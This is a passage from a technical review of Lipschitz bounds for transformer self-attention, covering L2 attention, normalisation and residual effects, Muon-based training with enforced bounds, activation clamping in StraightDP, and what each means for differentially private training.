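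In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the tokens can be any size. They consider a token equal to zero. All its dot products are zero, so it gives every token the same weight, and its output is a plain mean over the tokens. In the simplest case, where tokens are single numbers and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1, the derivative of this output with respect to the zero token is the variance of the N tokens plus 1/N. This derivative is unbounded because the other tokens can be spread arbitrarily far apart.

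For example, let the tokens be 0, 100 and −100. The first output is 0. If the first token moves to 0.1, the token at 100 gets about 22,000 times as much weight as the first token, and the output moves to almost 100, about 1,000 times as far as the input moved. With tokens at 1,000 and −1,000, a move of 0.01 has the same effect on the weights, and the ratio is about 100,000. Limiting the norms of the matrices would not help, since they are already 1. Kim and colleagues also showed that adding biases to the queries and keys does not solve the problem.

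### Changing the weights or bounding the tokens

Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, in which the weights depend on distance instead of a dot product. Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(−‖Q xᵢ − K xⱼ‖²/√d), and Q and K must be the same matrix. In the example, the token at 0 now puts a weight of 1 on itself and almost 0 on the distant tokens, so its output follows its own position. With tokens at 0, t and −t, the slope at 0 never exceeds about 1.65 for any t.

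Requiring Q to equal K ensures that every token is at distance zero from itself. If the query were instead 2x and the key x, a token at t would be equally far from its own key and from the key of a token at 3t, and a tiny move would shift the average from one to the other.

The bound for L2 attention depends on the weights and the number of tokens N, but not on the tokens' magnitude. In Euclidean distance, it grows as √N log N. For 1,000 tokens and 64-dimensional queries, it is about 74 times a product of matrix norms.

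Kim and colleagues tested L2 attention on a character-level language model, using a fixed learning rate. With four layers, the test loss was 1.032 for ordinary attention, 1.040 for L2 attention, and 1.135 for scaled L2 attention, which divides each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound. Adding layers removed most of the difference. The best losses were 1.017 for ordinary attention with 8 layers, 1.008 for L2 attention with 12, and 1.029 for scaled L2 attention with 16. Ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while the other two versions trained stably with 18. Only the attention was constrained, so these figures do not show how accurate a fully bounded transformer would be.

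The alternative is to keep ordinary attention and limit the tokens. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a bound for n tokens of length at most R. For masked attention, in which each token uses only itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models, the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n), where A = KᵀQ/√d.

If both norms are 1 and a text has 1,000 tokens, the bound is about 77 for R = 1 and about 5,500 for R = 10.

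The slope can in fact grow as √n. If all n tokens give nearly all their attention weight to the same token, moving that token by a small vector moves all n outputs by the same vector, and the combined change is √n times as long. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs to the language model BERT for which the slope grew at this rate. On real text it grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of n.

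*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that assuming bounded inputs is not a significant limitation, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. This guarantees that a Lipschitz constant exists, but a privacy proof requires its value. As Kim and colleagues point out, the range of tokens entering each later layer depends on the weights of earlier layers, and the resulting constant may be too large to be useful.

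### Normalisation and residual connections

Most transformers already bound the norms of the tokens that enter attention. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm divides the entries by their root mean square. Both then apply a learned scale, so the bound R depends only on the layer's parameters.

Normalization layers can be very steep. Rescaling a vector of length 0.001 to length 1 multiplies small changes perpendicular to it by 1,000. Castin and colleagues suggest bounding RMSNorm and attention together with their formula for R = 1, but that formula covers only the attention, and RMSNorm's slope is unbounded near zero. Software usually limits the slope by adding a small constant to the variance before dividing. With a common choice of 10⁻⁵, LayerNorm's slope can still reach about 316 before the learned scale is applied, and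 multiplying the bounds for two such layers gives 100,000.

As in image networks, a residual connection x + g(x) can double the Lipschitz bound at every block when g is 1-Lipschitz, so 24 blocks reach 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Replacing each sum with the weighted average (23/24)x + (1/24)g(x) keeps the bound at 1. The direct path still carries (23/24)²⁴, or about 36%, of the original signal to the end. If each g has constant 2 instead, the bound for all 24 connections is about 2.7.

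### Transformers with enforced constants

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, used averaged connections and enforced limits on every weight matrix throughout training. They removed the normalisation layers and capped the size of the token vectors entering the network. They divided the dot products in attention by d instead of √d, and divided the attention output by 3.

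They measure a token by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries, and a change to a text by the largest change to any token. This distance removes the factor of √n, because moving one influential token changes no output by more than that token moved. The Lipschitz constant of their attention, before the division by 3, is at most the larger of 1 and ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖), where q, k and v are the tokens multiplied by Q, K and V. The constant is therefore at most 1 if q, k and v all have norm at most 1.

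The choice of optimiser turned out to matter. AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, puts no fixed limit on the spectral norm of an update. Muon makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, so the update's norm is at most the learning rate η. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, so the norm after a step is at most

‖W‖(1 − λη) + η.

If a matrix's norm starts at or below 1/λ, it therefore never exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, for example, the limit is 10. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this limit to calculate a Lipschitz bound for a whole network, allowing for errors in Muon's approximation.

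This limit would still hold if privacy noise were added. Muon would receive the noisy gradient, and anything it did to that gradient would be post-processing. But making the singular values equal also strengthens the weakest directions in an update, which may be mostly noise in private training. Newhouse and colleagues did not train privately, so their results do not show how much this would matter.

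They also developed constraints that shrink only the singular values that are too large. Their soft cap replaces each singular value s with s − αs³, then applies s + αs³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a value of 1 becomes 0.973, while a value of 0.2 hardly changes. A formula sets α at each step so that the cap cancels the largest increase Muon could cause. A hard cap directly approximates min(s, limit), which is the true projection onto matrices of limited spectral norm. An exact version would therefore avoid the bias that comes from dividing the whole matrix by its norm.

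In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached lower losses with lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. For fully connected networks with about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the bound was 15.2 with Muon and the soft cap, and 7,619 with AdamW and weight decay. A transformer with 2 million weights, trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a larger public baseline, but that baseline used AdamW and may not have been well tuned.

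The results were much worse at 145 million weights. The table gives the percentage of tokens in internet text that each model predicted correctly. All models trained on 0.7 billion tokens except the one with a norm limit of 16, which used 2.8 billion.

| Norm limit | Constraint | Proven bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2 | 5.05 | 14 |
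| 8 | Hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8 | 3.81 | 71 |
| 8 | Soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 3.57 | 292 |
| 8 | Spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2 | 3.58 | 103 |
| 16 | Spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 3.28 | 160 |
| None | Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4 | 3.28 | 148,480 |

At a loss of 5.05, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the ordinary transformer. Matching the ordinary model took four times as much text and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large for any practical use. In private training, noise proportional to that bound would obscure any gradient.

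The bound becomes so large because the limit on token size grows with each attention block, and the bound for attention grows with the square of that size. With a norm limit of 16, the two matrices that act on the values in an attention block can make a token 256 times as large. After the residual connection averages the result with the block's input, the limit on token size has grown by a factor of (23 + 256)/24, or about 11.6. Each attention block therefore multiplies the total bound by more than the last.

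The real slope is probably far smaller than the bound. The largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues observed in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, far below what the bound allows. But the privacy guarantee has to cover the steepest slope over all permitted inputs, which cannot be determined from activations on ordinary text.

Even the bound of 10 needs care. Spectral normalisation with two rounds of power iteration left norms about 10% above their limit, so a proof cannot assume that the norms stay within it. The published formula for MLP blocks also corrects twice for the slope of the activation function, GeLU. The network already divides GeLU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the formula divides the block's bound by 1.1289 again. With norms of 1, removing the second division across 12 MLP blocks raises the network's bound by about 6%.

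### Weight norms in 2026

Several groups have since worked on controlling weight norms under Muon, mainly to keep training stable. In *Musec* (2026), the norms in a medium-sized language model reached 300 to 400 under plain Muon, but stayed below 10 when the optimiser clipped singular values. The existing method MuonClip limits only the query and key matrices, so the norms of the others remained high. *Muown* (2026) found a similar upward drift in a transformer with 500 million weights. Each matrix's norm rose with the length of its longest row, and controlling the row lengths curbed both. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) describes a version of Muon designed to hold each matrix at a chosen norm throughout training.

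These methods make individual layers easier to control, but a norm of 10 is still large for a product bound, since two matrices with that norm give an MLP block a Lipschitz constant of up to 100. Another line of work redesigns the layers. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds them from gradient flows, much as Murari and colleagues did for residual networks, and studies which functions the resulting transformers can approximate.

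### Bounding the activations instead

StraightDP, the image generator of Che and colleagues, does not use a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. It is a rectified-flow transformer, which learns to turn random noise into an image by moving along a straight line between them. Between blocks, a clamp replaces each token h with

h · min(1, B/‖h‖).

The clamp is 1-Lipschitz and bounds the tokens that enter the next block. The experiments used a length limit of B = 16. The model has two further constraints. The caption can influence the image only in the last block, and the model computes attention to image tokens and caption tokens separately.

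Training still clips each record's gradient, so the privacy guarantee does not depend on the clamp. The clamp is meant to make training work better under noise, as are the tempered sigmoids of Papernot and colleagues.

Che and colleagues trained the generator with the constraints in place, first on public images of Japanese characters and then privately on MNIST digits. They also used part of the privacy budget on noisy averages for each digit, which helped guide the generator. The table compares versions with and without all three constraints, for δ = 0.00001. Accuracy is the percentage of real digits labelled correctly by a classifier trained on generated images.

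| ε | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained | Relative change | FID, unconstrained | FID, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.8 | 78.8 | −7% | 51.5 | 69.5 |
| 1 | 72.4 | 69.7 | −4% | 66.7 | 75.1 |
| 0.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | +4% | 81.2 | 85.7 |
| 0.3 | 44.3 | 56.1 | +27% | 94.1 | 100.3 |

The constraints lowered accuracy under weak privacy and raised it under strong privacy, when the noise was greatest. At ε = 0.5, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Image quality, measured by FID, was worse at every ε. At ε = 0.3, the clamp alone raised accuracy from 44.3% to 53.5%, so it accounts for most of the gain. However, the settings for the constrained networks also included a spectral cap of 1, so limits on the weights may have contributed.

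The gain also disappeared when the generator worked on compressed images with 32 values each instead of on pixels. In this version, the constraints lowered accuracy at every ε. At ε = 0.3, accuracy was 68.2% without them and 63.3% with them, both higher than the best result on pixels.

Che and colleagues attribute the gain to more even gradient lengths. At ε = 0.3, the 90th percentile of gradient length was 1.61 times the median without the constraints and 1.46 times with them. But the share of gradients that exceeded the clipping threshold fell only from 14% to 13%, which seems too little to explain a gain of 12 percentage points. The clamp may also help by stopping noisy weights from producing very large activations. Papernot and colleagues saw activations grow this way in private networks with ReLU, and preventing that growth would explain why the clamp helps more as the noise increases.

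The constraints have to be present from the start of training. Adding them to a trained model reduced accuracy to 2%. Che and colleagues therefore could not use them in their larger experiment, which adapted an existing image generator with 2 billion weights.

### Is a global constant worth the cost?

Che and colleagues argue that attention does not need a Lipschitz constant if clamps bound its inputs directly. This is correct if the trainer clips gradients, since clipping provides the privacy guarantee for any network. Training without clipping requires a proven limit on the parameter gradients, and bounding the activations is only half of that proof. The choice therefore depends on whether avoiding clipping is worth the loss of accuracy. For transformers, the evidence so far favours clipping. Newhouse and colleagues lost almost half of their 145-million-weight model's accuracy to reach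 a Lipschitz bound of 10, even without privacy noise, while VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, was trained with clipped gradients.

StraightDP's results do not establish that bounded activations provide most of the benefit of a Lipschitz network. Its clamp clearly improved accuracy in only one setting, and Che and colleagues did not compare it with a network that had a global Lipschitz constant. Training with the clamp also still requires computing and clipping each record's gradient, which Clipless DP-SGD was designed to avoid.

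The two approaches could be combined. Clamping every token in the model of Newhouse and colleagues to an RMS size of 1 before each block would stop the attention bound from growing from block to block. With a norm limit of 16, their attention formula would give a total bound of about 10⁵⁴ instead of 10²⁶⁴. That is still too large to be useful for privacy, so the weight norms would also have to be reduced.

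A language model would face a further problem even with a small Lipschitz constant. Each matrix acts on every token, so actual gradients can be much smaller than the bound, as happened with image patches in the MLP-Mixer of Béthune and colleagues. If the tokens of a 1,024-token text contribute equally long, perpendicular terms to the gradient, the length of their sum is 1/32, or about 3%, of the bound. The length of VaultGemma's noise vector was about 4% of its clipping threshold. Noise scaled to 4% of such a bound instead would be longer than the average gradient.

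None of these projects privately trained a language model of any size using only analytic bounds. Newhouse and colleagues mention privacy only as a possible use of their method.
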